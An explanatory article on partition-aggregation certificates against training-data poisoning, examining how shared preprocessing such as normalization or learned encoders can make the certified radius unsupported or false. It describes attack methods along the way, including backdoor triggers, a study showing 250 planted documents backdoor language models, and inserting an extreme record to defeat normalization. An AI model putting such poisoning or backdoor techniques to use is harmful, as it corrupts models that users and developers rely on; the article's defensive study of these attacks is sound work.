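# Shared preprocessing in partition-aggregation defenses against data poisoning

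## How partition aggregation defends against poisoned data

Partition aggregation trains a classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of several classes) so that an attacker who tampers with a few training samples cannot change its answers. The defender splits the training set into k disjoint partitions, trains a separate sub-model on each, and has the sub-models vote on every new input. Each tampered sample sits in only one partition, so it can change at most one vote, and a class with a clear lead still wins if a few votes change. The defender can compute from the size of the lead how many tampered samples are guaranteed not to change the answer.

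This defense depends on the sub-models sharing nothing that an attacker could influence. In practice, engineers often compute average pixel values, fit a vocabulary, remove duplicates, or choose a learning rate on the whole dataset before splitting it. Every sub-model then uses the result, so a single sample may influence every vote.

### Data poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning as any attack during the training stage and sorts the attacks by their aim. Availability attacks make a model worse at everything. Targeted attacks change its predictions on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks plant a trigger. For example, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them, and the trained model then assigns any image with that patch to the class the attacker chose. Outside the laboratory, spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam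 filter, and someone fed near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified the family.

An attacker may need very few samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents planted to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size 250 documents were enough, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A tolerance of "1% poisoned data" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many samples that is. Partition aggregation's guarantee is expressed as a number of samples.

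Many other defences search the training set for suspicious samples and remove them. NIST notes that this works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. A filter that catches every known attack may still miss a new one, whereas a certificate's guarantee also covers new attacks, within limits that the defender has to state in advance.

### What a certificate promises

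Those limits on what the attacker may change, and how much, make up the threat model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) allows the attacker to insert and delete training samples. Each insertion or deletion is one edit. Altering a sample counts as two edits, because it means deleting the old version and inserting a new one. If T is the training set before the attack and U is the training set after it, the size of the attack is |T ⊖ U|, the number of samples that appear in only one of the two sets.

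The attacker can put anything in an inserted sample, and the guarantee does not rely on secrecy. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* and assume an attacker who knows the architecture, dataset, training order and training settings.

A certificate is a proof that the predicted class for a given test input x would stay the same if the same training procedure were run on any training set within r edits of the actual one. The largest r that the proof covers is the certified radius of x. This radius varies between inputs, and some inputs have none.

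The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both gets right and certifies against r edits. The certificate also assumes that the test input x is fixed. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the harder case, in which the attacker perturbs both the training data and the test input. Partition aggregation gives some protection against backdoors, since the defender can compute the certified radius of an image that already carries the trigger. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger would fail to fool a model trained on clean data.

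The defender's training set does not have to be clean. Suppose it contains 50,000 images, six of them planted, and the defender computes a radius of 10 for some input. The clean set is six edits away, which is within the radius, so training on it would have given the same prediction for that input. The defender can rely on this without knowing which six images are bad.

### The algorithm

Levine and Feizi called their method Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It is still the usual starting point. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as the most prominent scheme of its kind and build their own on it.

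DPA first assigns each training sample to one of k partitions using a hash function, a fixed rule h that turns a sample t into a whole number. The sample goes to the partition whose index is h(t) modulo k, the remainder after dividing h(t) by k. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as h(t). With k = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 101,337 goes to partition 37, because 101,337 = 2,026 × 50 + 37. Since the rule uses only the image itself, adding, deleting or reordering other images doesn't change its partition.

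The partitions are only roughly equal in size, which does not affect the proof. An attacker who knows the rule might steer a planted image towards a chosen partition by brightening a pixel or two. Wang and Feizi made this harder by using a randomly weighted pixel sum, but the guarantee does not depend on their change, because the proof already assumes that every edit lands where it does the most damage.

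Next, the defender runs the same learning procedure separately on each partition to produce k sub-models. The procedure must be deterministic, meaning that the same partition always yields the same sub-model.

At test time every sub-model classifies the input x, and n_c(x) is the number of sub-models that choose class c. The class with the most votes wins, even without a majority. A tie goes to the class with the smaller index, and this rule can add one edit to the radius.

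### The radius and its proof

Let c be the winning class on the training set T. Levine and Feizi's theorem gives the radius as

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The term 𝟙[c′ < c] corrects for ties. It equals 1 if the rival class c′ has the smaller index, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The radius is the lead over the strongest rival, minus one vote if that rival wins ties, then halved and rounded down. For any training set U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ ρ(x), the vote on x still returns c.

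The proof is short.

1. An inserted or deleted sample belongs to exactly one partition, the one its hash value picks out, and all other samples stay where they were. So r edits change the contents of at most r partitions.
2. A partition with unchanged contents yields the same sub-model as before, and that sub-model gives the same answer on x. So at most r votes change.
3. A changed vote reduces the lead of c over a rival c′ by at most two. The worst case is a vote that moves from c straight to c′, since c loses one vote and c′ gains one. A vote that moves from c to some third class costs only one.
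4. After r edits, then, the lead over c′ is at least n_c − n_c′ − 2r. To stay ahead, c needs a lead of at least 0 if it wins ties against c′, and at least 1 if it loses them. Both cases fit into one condition: 2r ≤ n_c − n_c′ − 𝟙[c′ < c].
5. The condition has to hold for every rival. The strictest case is the rival with the largest n_c′ + 𝟙[c′ < c], and dividing by two and rounding down gives the formula.

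If 35 of 50 sub-models vote for class A and 15 for class B, A leads by 20 votes. If A also has the smaller index, it wins ties, so there is no tie correction and the radius is 20/2, or 10. Ten edits can at worst turn ten A votes into B votes, which leaves a 25 to 25 tie that A wins. An eleventh edit could make it 24 to 26. If B had the smaller index, the radius would be 19/2 rounded down, or 9. Ghitu and Wicker use a simpler condition that ignores the tie rule. They require a lead of at least 2r + 1, which also gives 9 here.

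A radius of 10 covers ten added images, ten deleted ones, or any five altered ones. Changing an image's label counts as two edits, but it can affect only one vote. The pixel sum doesn't depend on the label, so the old and new versions fall into the same partition.

The radius is a lower bound on the number of edits a prediction can withstand, and often a cautious one. For eleven edits to succeed in the example, each has to land in a different one of the 35 partitions behind the A votes and turn its sub-model to B on its own. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, identify this as the key worst-case assumption behind the certificate. Real attacks usually need more than one sample per sub-model. Wang and Feizi tested a crude backdoor, a black square in the middle of the picture, on a reduced-resolution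 version of the ImageNet photo collection. With 16 partitions, no certificate can exceed 8 edits. Yet when they planted 32 patched images, the attack worked on only 22.5% of test images, against 70.3% for a single model trained on everything. With 384 patched images, the extra protection had almost disappeared, and the rates were 97.3% and 98.3%. Beyond the radius, the defence may help a good deal or hardly at all, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which.

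### More partitions, weaker sub-models

The number of partitions limits the radius. When all k sub-models agree, the lead is k votes, so no prediction can have a radius above k/2. In the example with 50 sub-models, the maximum is 25. A defender who wants to withstand hundreds of edits needs at least twice that many partitions.

But every added partition leaves less data for each sub-model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table's last column gives the number of edits at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

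| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Images per partition, about | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
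| GTSRB | 100 | 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the digits, adding partitions still helps. A sub-model trained on about 20 digits is wrong half the time, but the wrong votes are spread over nine classes, so the correct class usually gets the most votes and the ensemble is right 93% of the time. The photographs are harder to classify. Going from 50 to 250 partitions raises the maximum possible radius from 25 edits to 125, but the median radius falls from 9 to 5 because weak sub-models disagree, which shrinks the winning class's lead. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble is right on fewer than half of the images, so there is no median radius to report.

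Partitioning still lowers accuracy when the training set is much larger. On the reduced ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, Wang and Feizi's single model was 52.5% accurate. Three partitions lowered this to 35.9%, and sixteen to 18.3%. They made the networks narrower as the number of partitions grew, to save computation, but that explains little of the drop. A single network of the width they used for four partitions reached 50.7% when trained on all the data, whereas the vote of four such networks, each trained on a quarter of the data, reached 32.1%.

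Their rule of thumb is to divide the dataset size by the number of samples a sub-model needs to come close to the target accuracy. If a decent sub-model takes 100,000 images, 1.2 million images will support about twelve partitions. Scarce labels keep the number of usable partitions very low. Gosch and colleagues split the training labels of Cora-ML, a network of documents in seven classes. With 281 partitions, each sub-model had an average of four labels, fewer than the number of classes. Even 80 partitions cut accuracy to about 40%, from nearly 79% for one model trained without a split.

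Mohgaonkar and colleagues doubt that so many partitions are always necessary. They calculated how many label flips each sub-model can withstand, rather than assuming that one flip is enough to change a sub-model's vote, and combined the results into a certificate for the whole vote. On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularized sub-models, ten partitions then certified a median of 219 label flips, against 173 for a thousand partitions. This weakens the case for heavy splitting, but only partly, because the result covers only flipped labels and the figures come from an analysis that treats the networks as infinitely wide. A defender facing inserted and deleted samples, with sub-models whose inner workings nobody has analysed, must still rely on counting votes.

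Sub-models can also share preprocessing to reduce the accuracy lost by training on small partitions. Levine and Feizi trained their sub-models on image features learned once from the whole training set, without its labels, and recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. They claimed a guarantee for this version only against attackers who change labels but not images.

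## What the proof assumes, and how to account for a leak

Levine and Feizi state their theorem for a learning procedure f, a hash function h and a number of partitions k that stay the same whatever the training set contains. Sub-model i votes f(P_i, x) on an input x, where P_i is its partition, and no other training data can influence that vote. Shared preprocessing adds one more ingredient. Let s(T) be the shared output, which the defender computes from the whole training set T. It might be an average, a vocabulary, or an encoder (a network that turns an input into a list of features on which a small classifier is trained). The vote of sub-model i is now

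$$f_i^T(x) = f\left(P_i^T,\; s(T),\; x\right)$$

where the superscript shows which training set the partition comes from. The notation also covers a learning rate that the defender chose by looking at the data. It even covers steps that remove samples, since s(T) can be a list of samples for every sub-model to leave out.

### The step that fails

The proof compares T with a training set U that differs from it in at most r partitions. For all the other partitions, it uses the implication

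$$P_i^T = P_i^U \;\Rightarrow\; f_i^T(x) = f_i^U(x)$$

With a shared output, equal partitions are no longer enough. The implication becomes

$$P_i^T = P_i^U \;\text{ and }\; s(T) = s(U) \;\Rightarrow\; f_i^T(x) = f_i^U(x)$$

Suppose there are 50 partitions, and the attacker inserts a sample that changes the shared output s into partition 37. The other 49 partitions are unchanged, but their sub-models now train with a different s, so any of them may vote differently. The rest of the proof still holds, but one edit may now change up to 50 votes instead of one.

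A leak is a route by which an edit in one partition changes a sub-model trained on another. In symbols, a pipeline leaks if there are two training sets T and U, one edit apart, and a partition P_i that is the same in both, such that f(P_i, s(T), x) ≠ f(P_i, s(U), x) for some input x. The reach of the pipeline is the largest number of sub-models that one edit can change. Plain DPA has a reach of 1. If a shared output goes to every sub-model, the reach can be as high as k.

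A leak can occur even when the partitions are disjoint. Federated Averaging, a method for training one model on many devices, also gives each device its own part of the data. But it regularly averages the local models' weights and sends the average back to every device, so each local model soon depends on every device's data. Levine and Feizi point out that the method has no robustness guarantee and that one would be hard to derive.

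### Unsupported certificates and false ones

The radius formula uses only the vote counts, so a defender can compute it whether or not the pipeline leaks. A vote of 35 to 15 gives a radius of 10 either way. If shared features make the sub-models agree more often, the formula returns a larger radius.

A certificate is unsupported when the theorem behind it no longer applies. It is false when some training set within the stated radius would give a different class. Every false certificate is therefore unsupported, but an unsupported certificate can still be true.

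For example, suppose 50 sub-models classify patients from blood readings, and the defender first divides each reading by the largest value of that reading in the whole dataset. The attacker inserts one record with readings a million times too high, so the division shrinks all the genuine readings to nearly zero. If the sub-models are neural networks that train for a fixed number of steps, they may fail to separate the classes and all predict the same one. If that is class B, that one record has overturned a vote of 35 to 15 for class A, and the radius of 10 was false.

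Now suppose the sub-models are decision trees, which compare each reading with thresholds halfway between training samples. Dividing all the readings, including those of the patient to be classified, by a different number scales the thresholds in proportion and changes no prediction, apart from rounding errors. The 49 sub-models on untouched partitions therefore still give the same answers, even though the shared output has changed. There is no leak, the certificate is true, and the defender can justify it by adding this argument about trees to the proof.

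A successful attack inside the radius proves a certificate false, but a failed attack does not support it, because the certificate has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. The same leak can falsify the certificates of some test inputs and leave others true, since the sub-models may agree on an easy input whatever the shared output is.

### When a shared step does no harm

A local step uses only one sample, as in resizing an image, or only the samples of one partition. It causes no difficulty because it is part of f. For a shared step, the proof must show that s(T) and s(U) are equal.

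One possible reason is that the attacker cannot alter the data that goes into the step. Levine and Feizi rely on this for the image features that their sub-models share. Changing labels does not change the images, so the encoder stays the same and the original implication holds. If the threat model lets the attacker replace even one image, the encoder may change and the argument fails.

A shared output is also harmless if it dates from before the attacker could act, provided the defender would use the same output with the altered training set. The defender can then treat it as a constant inside f, and the theorem applies unchanged. For example, a vocabulary from last year meets this condition if the attacker arrived this year and the defender keeps using it, but not if the defender refits it every month on newly collected text.

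Other shared outputs depend on data that the attacker can alter, but a small attack provably leaves them unchanged. Take 50,001 images, each with a brightness rounded to a whole number, and let the shared output be the median brightness. Suppose 24,000 images are darker than 118, 1,500 are exactly 118, and 24,501 are brighter. The median is the brightness of the 25,001st image in order of brightness, which is 118. To raise the median above 118, the attacker has to insert about 1,000 brighter images or delete about 1,000 of those at or below 118. Lowering it below 118 takes about 2,000 edits, so ten edits cannot change it in either direction.

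In general, if no attack of up to q edits changes the shared output, the defender can certify an input x against up to q or ρ(x) edits, whichever is smaller, where ρ(x) is the radius from the vote. For an input with a radius of 10, using the median does not reduce the certified radius.

The output has to stay exactly the same. Almost any edit changes the mean brightness of the images, if only in the fifth decimal place. Even a change that small can switch the vote of a sub-model that is nearly undecided about an input, and the vote counts do not show which sub-models are nearly undecided.

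### Counting the sub-models that one edit can change

When the shared output can change, the defender may still be able to limit the number of sub-models it affects. Gosch and colleagues give a theorem for this in their work on graphs. They divide a dataset into objects known to be clean and objects that the attacker may have poisoned. Every sub-model receives all the clean objects and its own share of the poisonable ones. The hash function that assigns a poisonable object to a partition may use all the clean objects, but no other poisonable object.

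Which objects are clean depends on the attack. In a network of linked documents, an attacker might flip the documents' labels. The labels are then poisonable, while the text features and links are clean, and the hash function assigns each label to a partition based on its document's features. If the attacker adds or deletes links instead, the links are poisonable, and the hash function assigns each link based on the combined features of the two documents it joins. In both cases, the defender may compute anything from the clean objects and give it to every sub-model. This generalizes the first exemption above.

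The theorem also contains a factor d_h, the largest number of partitions that one unit of attack can change. If D is the original dataset, D̃ the poisoned one and d(D, D̃) the size of the attack, the prediction stays the same as long as

$$d_h \cdot d(D, \tilde D) \;\le\; \rho(x)$$

where ρ(x) is the usual radius from the vote. The proof is the original one, except that an attack of size r can now change up to d_h·r votes instead of r. Gosch and colleagues include the factor for schemes that copy an object into several partitions. In their own experiments each label or link belongs to one partition and d_h is 1. They also generate extra labels for each partition separately, which keeps it at 1.

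A leak differs slightly from copying because it changes sub-models whose partitions stay the same. The theorem still applies, since the proof uses d_h only to bound the number of changed votes. With a reach of R, the certified radius is ρ(x)/R, rounded down.

In the example with 35 votes for A and 15 for B, ρ(x) is 10. A reach of 3 cuts the radius to 3, because three edits change at most nine votes, while four could change twelve. A reach of 10 leaves a radius of 1. With a reach of 11, one edit can change the vote to 24 for A and 26 for B, so the radius is 0. It is also 0 if the reach is all 50 sub-models.

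The defender has to prove the limit R for every training set an attack could pass through, as well as for the original set T. An attack of r edits turns T into U one edit at a time, and the proof adds up the sub-models that change at each step. A limit of 3 that holds only for T would not bound this total if the first edit could create a dataset in which the second edit changes 20 sub-models.

Adding partitions can compensate for a small reach but not a large one. With k partitions and a reach of R, the radius cannot exceed k/(2R). To withstand 10 edits with a reach of 3, a defender needs at least 60 partitions, even if all the sub-models agree, whereas plain DPA needs 20. Each sub-model then has a third as much data. Adding partitions doesn't help if the reach grows with their number. For example, if one edit can change every sub-model, R equals k and the limit is always half an edit.

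Levine and Feizi mention a similar case from ordinary ensemble methods, where one recommendation for accuracy is to train each sub-model on a random half of the data. Each sample then enters about half of the sub-models. If it reached exactly k/2 of them, the defender could certify at most one edit, and only when the vote is unanimous.

### Overlap by design

An edit can change several sub-models without weakening the certificate, if the defender plans for it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses every training sample in several sub-models and certifies slightly more predictions than DPA does.

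Finite Aggregation splits the training set into k·d partitions and trains k·d sub-models, each on d of the partitions. Each sub-model still trains on 1/k of the data, as in DPA. Each sample is in the training data of d sub-models, so the reach is d. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 partitions of about 31 CIFAR-10 images, and each of the 1,600 sub-models trains on 32 partitions, or about 1,000 images.

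Dividing by the reach would give roughly the same guarantee as DPA. One edit changes d times as many votes, but the ensemble also has d times as many votes in total, and so a lead about d times as large. The improvement comes from knowing which d sub-models use each partition and how they vote now. DPA's proof has to assume that every changed vote moves from the winner c to the rival c′. But some of the d sub-models may already vote for c′, and the attacker gains nothing by changing them. An edit in partition j can therefore reduce the lead of c over c′ by at most

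$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i \in I(j)} \left(1 + \mathbb{1}[f_i(x) = c] - \mathbb{1}[f_i(x) = c']\right)$$

where I(j) is the set of d sub-models that use partition j. A sub-model that votes for c contributes 2 to the sum, one that votes for a third class contributes 1, and one that already votes for c′ contributes 0. To certify r edits against c′, the defender adds up the r largest values of Δ_j and checks that the total is no more than the lead over c′, minus one vote if c′ wins ties. The check has to succeed for every rival class.

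Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. In DPA with six sub-models, three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. A single edit can turn one cat vote into a dog vote, producing a two-to-two tie. With d = 2 there are twelve sub-models, and the same proportions give cat six votes and the others two each. If the two sub-models that share a partition never both vote for cat, one edit can remove at most one cat vote and add at most two dog votes, so cat still wins five to four.

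On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, DPA correctly classified and certified 46.4% of test images against 10 edits. Finite Aggregation with d = 32 raised this to 50.3%, and the ensemble's accuracy stayed at about 70%, but it required training 32 times as many sub-models. Gains were smaller for lower values of d, and in a few settings the result was slightly worse than DPA's. When Wang and colleagues applied both formulas to the same 1,600 sub-models, theirs gave a larger radius for 38% of test images, by 1.2 edits on average.

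The same calculation gives no guarantee for a shared encoder or average. If one edit can change every sub-model, the sum for that edit covers the whole ensemble and equals the number of sub-models plus the lead, which is always more than the lead.

### Checking every shared output the attacker could produce

Counting sub-models gives no guarantee when a single edit may change all of them. The defender can sometimes still get a guarantee by working out which values the shared output could take. Call s(U) a reachable output at r edits if the training set U is within r edits of T, and let S_r(T) be the set of these outputs. It always contains the current output s(T).

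For each reachable output s, the defender trains k sub-models on the partitions of T, as they are, but with s in place of s(T). The votes of these sub-models give a winning class and a radius ρ_s(x) in the usual way. The defender can certify the prediction c at r edits if

$$\text{for every } s \in S_r(T): \quad \text{the winning class is } c \;\text{ and }\; \rho_s(x) \ge r$$

Let U be any training set within r edits of T, and let s\* be U's shared output. The proof changes T to U in two stages.

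1. Keep the partitions of T and replace only the shared output, so that every sub-model uses s\*. Since s\* is reachable, the condition guarantees that this ensemble chooses c with a radius of at least r.
2. Keep s\* and replace the partitions of T with those of U. While s\* stays fixed, the pipeline is plain DPA with a constant built into the learning procedure. The original theorem applies, and r edits cannot change the class.

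The second stage ends with the same ensemble that training on U would produce, because s(U) = s\*. The prediction on U is therefore c.

Suppose that the shared output in the example can take three values.

| Shared output | Edits needed to produce it | Votes for A and B | Radius from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 0 | 35 to 15 | 10 |
| Second value | 4 | 32 to 18 | 7 |
| Third value | 9 | 22 to 28 | B wins |

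With seven edits, the attacker can produce only the current value and the second one. A wins under both with a radius of at least 7, so the defender can certify seven edits. The defender can't certify eight, because the radius under the second value is only 7. Dividing by the reach would give 0, since a new shared output may change all 50 sub-models.

When an attacker uses four of seven edits to change the shared output, each of those four also lands in a partition and can corrupt that partition's sub-model. The defender therefore cannot subtract the four from the seven, and the radius under the second value has to be at least 7.

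Training takes the most computation, since three possible outputs and 50 partitions require 150 sub-models. This is feasible for a learning rate chosen from a short list, but impossible for an encoder with millions of weights, because nobody can list the encoders that an attacker might produce. A defender who cannot determine S_r(T) exactly may use any set that contains it. The certificate remains valid, although the radius may be smaller than necessary.

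If the shared output can take any value in an interval, testing a hundred values proves nothing about those in between. The defender needs a mathematical proof that a sub-model's vote stays the same across the whole interval, but the proof doesn't have to cover every sub-model. Suppose it covers 30 of the 35 sub-models that vote for A. Counting all the others as votes for B gives a worst case of 30 to 20 and a radius of 5, provided the interval contains every output reachable with five edits.

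### What carries over from privacy research

Differential privacy has a similar problem with preprocessing. A randomized algorithm is differentially private if replacing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. More exactly, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any set of results under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small number δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Proofs of this property usually consider only the private algorithm and assume that one person's data affects only one of the records it receives. But if the analyst first filled in missing values with the average of the known values, one person's data affects many records.

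Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculated how much such steps weaken privacy. For each step, they bounded how many other records change when one record does, and how far any of them can move. When each feature is rescaled by its mean and standard deviation, changing one record can change all n records, but each by an amount proportional to 1/n, as long as no feature is nearly constant. With deduplication, far fewer records change, at most twice the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates, but a record can be removed entirely.

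The simplest analysis treats every changed record as if it belonged to a different person. Hu and colleagues show that for common private algorithms, the increase in ε depends on the number of changed records multiplied by how far they move, which is often much smaller than the number of records alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records have a missing value, and the analyst fills it in with the average. Changing one record can then alter 100 others, and the simple analysis multiplies ε by about 100. But if records have length at most 1, each of the 100 moves by at most 2/9,900. For the Laplace mechanism, a standard method that adds random noise to a result, their bound multiplies ε by only 1.02.

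Their proof has the same two stages as the one for reachable outputs. To compare two datasets, they construct a third, artificial one. It differs from one of the two in a single record, and from the other only because of the preprocessing. They bound each difference separately and combine the results.

Their count of changed records also helps bound the reach. If one edit can delete or alter at most p other samples, and altered samples stay in their partitions, the edit changes at most p + 1 sub-models. A filter that removes at most two other samples per edit therefore has a reach of at most 3.

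Their bound on how far a record moves doesn't help with partition aggregation on its own. A private algorithm adds noise that hides small changes in its input, but the sub-models here are deterministic, and a tiny change in the shared output can flip a vote. To use the bound, a defender would also need a proof that training and voting are insensitive to changes of that size.

The favourable privacy figures also hold only for collections of well-behaved datasets. Hu and colleagues describe bad cases, including one where adding a single record makes deduplication delete all the others, and note that analysts rarely care about such datasets. That may be reasonable for privacy in ordinary data, but a poisoning attacker can choose samples to create a bad case, so a poisoning certificate has to cover every dataset within the radius.

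Hu and colleagues use a method called Propose-Test-Release to obtain a guarantee for all datasets. Before releasing anything, the algorithm measures how many records would have to change to turn the actual dataset into a badly behaved one. It adds noise to this distance so that the test reveals little about any person, and refuses to answer if the noisy distance is too small. A defender against poisoning can use the same distance without the noise. If the nearest dataset with a different shared output is more than q edits away, the defender certifies no more than q edits, where q is the limit from the median example.

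### Bounding the training computation itself

Another line of work tries to bound everything that training could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* does this for a single model, without partitions or votes. During training, it keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter that contain every value the parameter could take under any allowed attack. At each step, it computes how far the attacker's samples could push the parameters and widens the limits accordingly. A prediction is certified if the final model gives the same class for every combination of parameters within the limits. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced an early version, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover removed and replaced samples and to use tighter kinds of limits.

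The idea resembles the reachable-outputs condition, with the model's parameters in place of the shared output. But the method as it stands does not cover preprocessing. It starts from data that is ready for training, and assumes that the attacker cannot influence the order of the samples, the initial parameters, or settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

Where Sosnin and colleagues do use preprocessing, they rely on the exemptions described above. For handwritten digits, they compress each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They note that this is sound because their attacker changes only labels. For retinal scans, they first train most of the network on data they treat as clean, then train the final layer on the suspect images and compute limits only for that layer. The certificates would be unsupported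 if an attacker could alter the digit images in the first case or the earlier scans in the second.

In principle, a defender could apply the method to the training of a shared encoder. The limits would enclose every reachable encoder, and the defender would then have to show that enough sub-models vote the same way for all of them. However, the limits quickly become too wide to be useful. Sosnin and colleagues tested a model with ten parameters, trained on 128 samples, against an attacker who flips one label. The tightest version of the method took 54 minutes. The fast version took about two seconds, but the total width of its limits was 22 times as large.

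Partition aggregation also gives stronger guarantees where both methods apply. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, it did better than the fast version in every comparison by Sosnin and colleagues. However, it needed 3,000 sub-models and about 20 hours of computation, while the fast version took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary and suggest combining them in future work.

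## Features learned from the whole dataset without labels

The image features that Levine and Feizi's sub-models share come from self-supervised learning, which needs no labels because it trains an encoder on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. RotNet trains the encoder to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. SimCLR uses contrastive learning. It makes two random variants of each image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the encoder to give the two variants similar features and different images different ones. After training, the defender keeps only the encoder.

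Levine and Feizi call their version with shared features Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation (SS-DPA). It trains one encoder on all the training images without their labels, using RotNet for handwritten digits and SimCLR for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Each sub-model is a small classifier that takes the encoder's features as input and learns only from the labels in its own partition. The sub-models vote as in DPA.

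The theorem would also cover other ways of learning from unlabeled images. But many of these mix labeled and unlabeled images throughout training, so each of the k sub-models would have to process the whole dataset. With a separate encoder, the defender processes the unlabeled images only once. After that, training one sub-model on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions takes 0.43 minutes, slightly less than in plain DPA.

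### Why flipped labels cannot change the encoder

SS-DPA's guarantee covers only label flips. Flipping a label doesn't change the images, so the encoder stays the same. Each image also stays in its partition, because SS-DPA sorts the images without using their labels and assigns them by their position in the sorted list. One flip therefore changes at most one vote, and the usual formula gives the radius in label flips.

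Training the encoder has to be deterministic too, so Levine and Feizi sort the images first and fix the random seed. They also assume that no image occurs twice with different labels. An attacker who only flips labels cannot create duplicate images.

Sharing the encoder makes a large difference on photographs. In each pair of figures below, DPA comes first and SS-DPA second.

| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius of DPA, in edits | Median radius of SS-DPA, in label flips |
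|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0%, 80.8% | 95.9%, 95.6% | 448 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5%, 57.7% | 93.4%, 93.9% | 509 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39%, 89.06% | 70.16%, 90.89% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2%, 86.3% | 55.7%, 90.3% | 5 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2%, 75.8% | 44.5%, 89.0% | none | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9%, 96.4% | 89.2%, 97.1% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6%, 95.0% | 55.9%, 96.8% | 4 | 50 |

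With the shared encoder, a sub-model trained on 200 labeled photographs is right 86% of the time. The sub-models then agree so often that the median radius on CIFAR-10 is close to its maximum of k/2 at both 50 and 250 partitions. The encoder adds little on the digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples.

The last two columns describe different attacks, but their medians can be compared for label flips, because a flip changes at most one vote in DPA too. Against flips alone, the median at 250 partitions is 124 for SS-DPA and 5 for DPA. DPA's median of 5 also holds for inserted images, whereas SS-DPA guarantees nothing against even one.

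Whether that matters depends on where the images come from. If a hospital takes its own scans and pays an outside firm to label them, an attacker at the firm can change only the labels. But unlabeled images are attractive largely because anyone can collect them in bulk from the web, where an attacker can also upload images.

### A tighter certificate for flipped labels

Mohgaonkar and colleagues keep the label-only setting and reuse Levine and Feizi's trained encoders. For each sub-model i and class c, their method, EnsembleCert, takes the smallest number of label flips in partition i that would make the sub-model vote for c. It then finds the combination of changed votes that overturns the result with the fewest total flips.

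Suppose ten sub-models vote 8 to 2 for class A over class B, and A wins ties. The attacker has to change four votes to make B win, so counting votes gives a radius of 3. If the four easiest sub-models to change need 30, 35, 40 and 45 flips, the attack takes 150 flips and the true radius is 149. With more classes, the attacker has more possible combinations, but the search is a form of the knapsack problem, and its running time grows only with the square of the number of partitions.

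Finding the number of flips for one sub-model is harder, since in general every set of flipped labels requires retraining. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this with very wide networks, which behave like a classical method called a support vector machine. With strong enough regularization, such a machine gives every training sample the same weight, whatever the labels are. For two classes, labeled +1 and −1, the prediction on x is then the sign of

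$$\sum_i y_i \, Q(x_i, x)$$

where y_i is the label of training sample x_i and Q measures how similar the network considers the two inputs to be. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term. If the terms are 9, 7, 5, 3 and −4, their sum is 20. Flipping the label behind the 9 lowers the sum to 2, and flipping the one behind the 7 as well lowers it to −12. The sub-model withstands one flip but not two, and no other choice does better for the attacker than taking the largest terms first.

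This is how 10 partitions could certify more label flips on CIFAR-10 than 1,000 partitions could. The difference was larger on the digits, where a related method certified a median of 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. A single wide network with no partitions certified some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An ensemble of 1,000 sub-models can certify at most 500 flips if the defender only counts votes.

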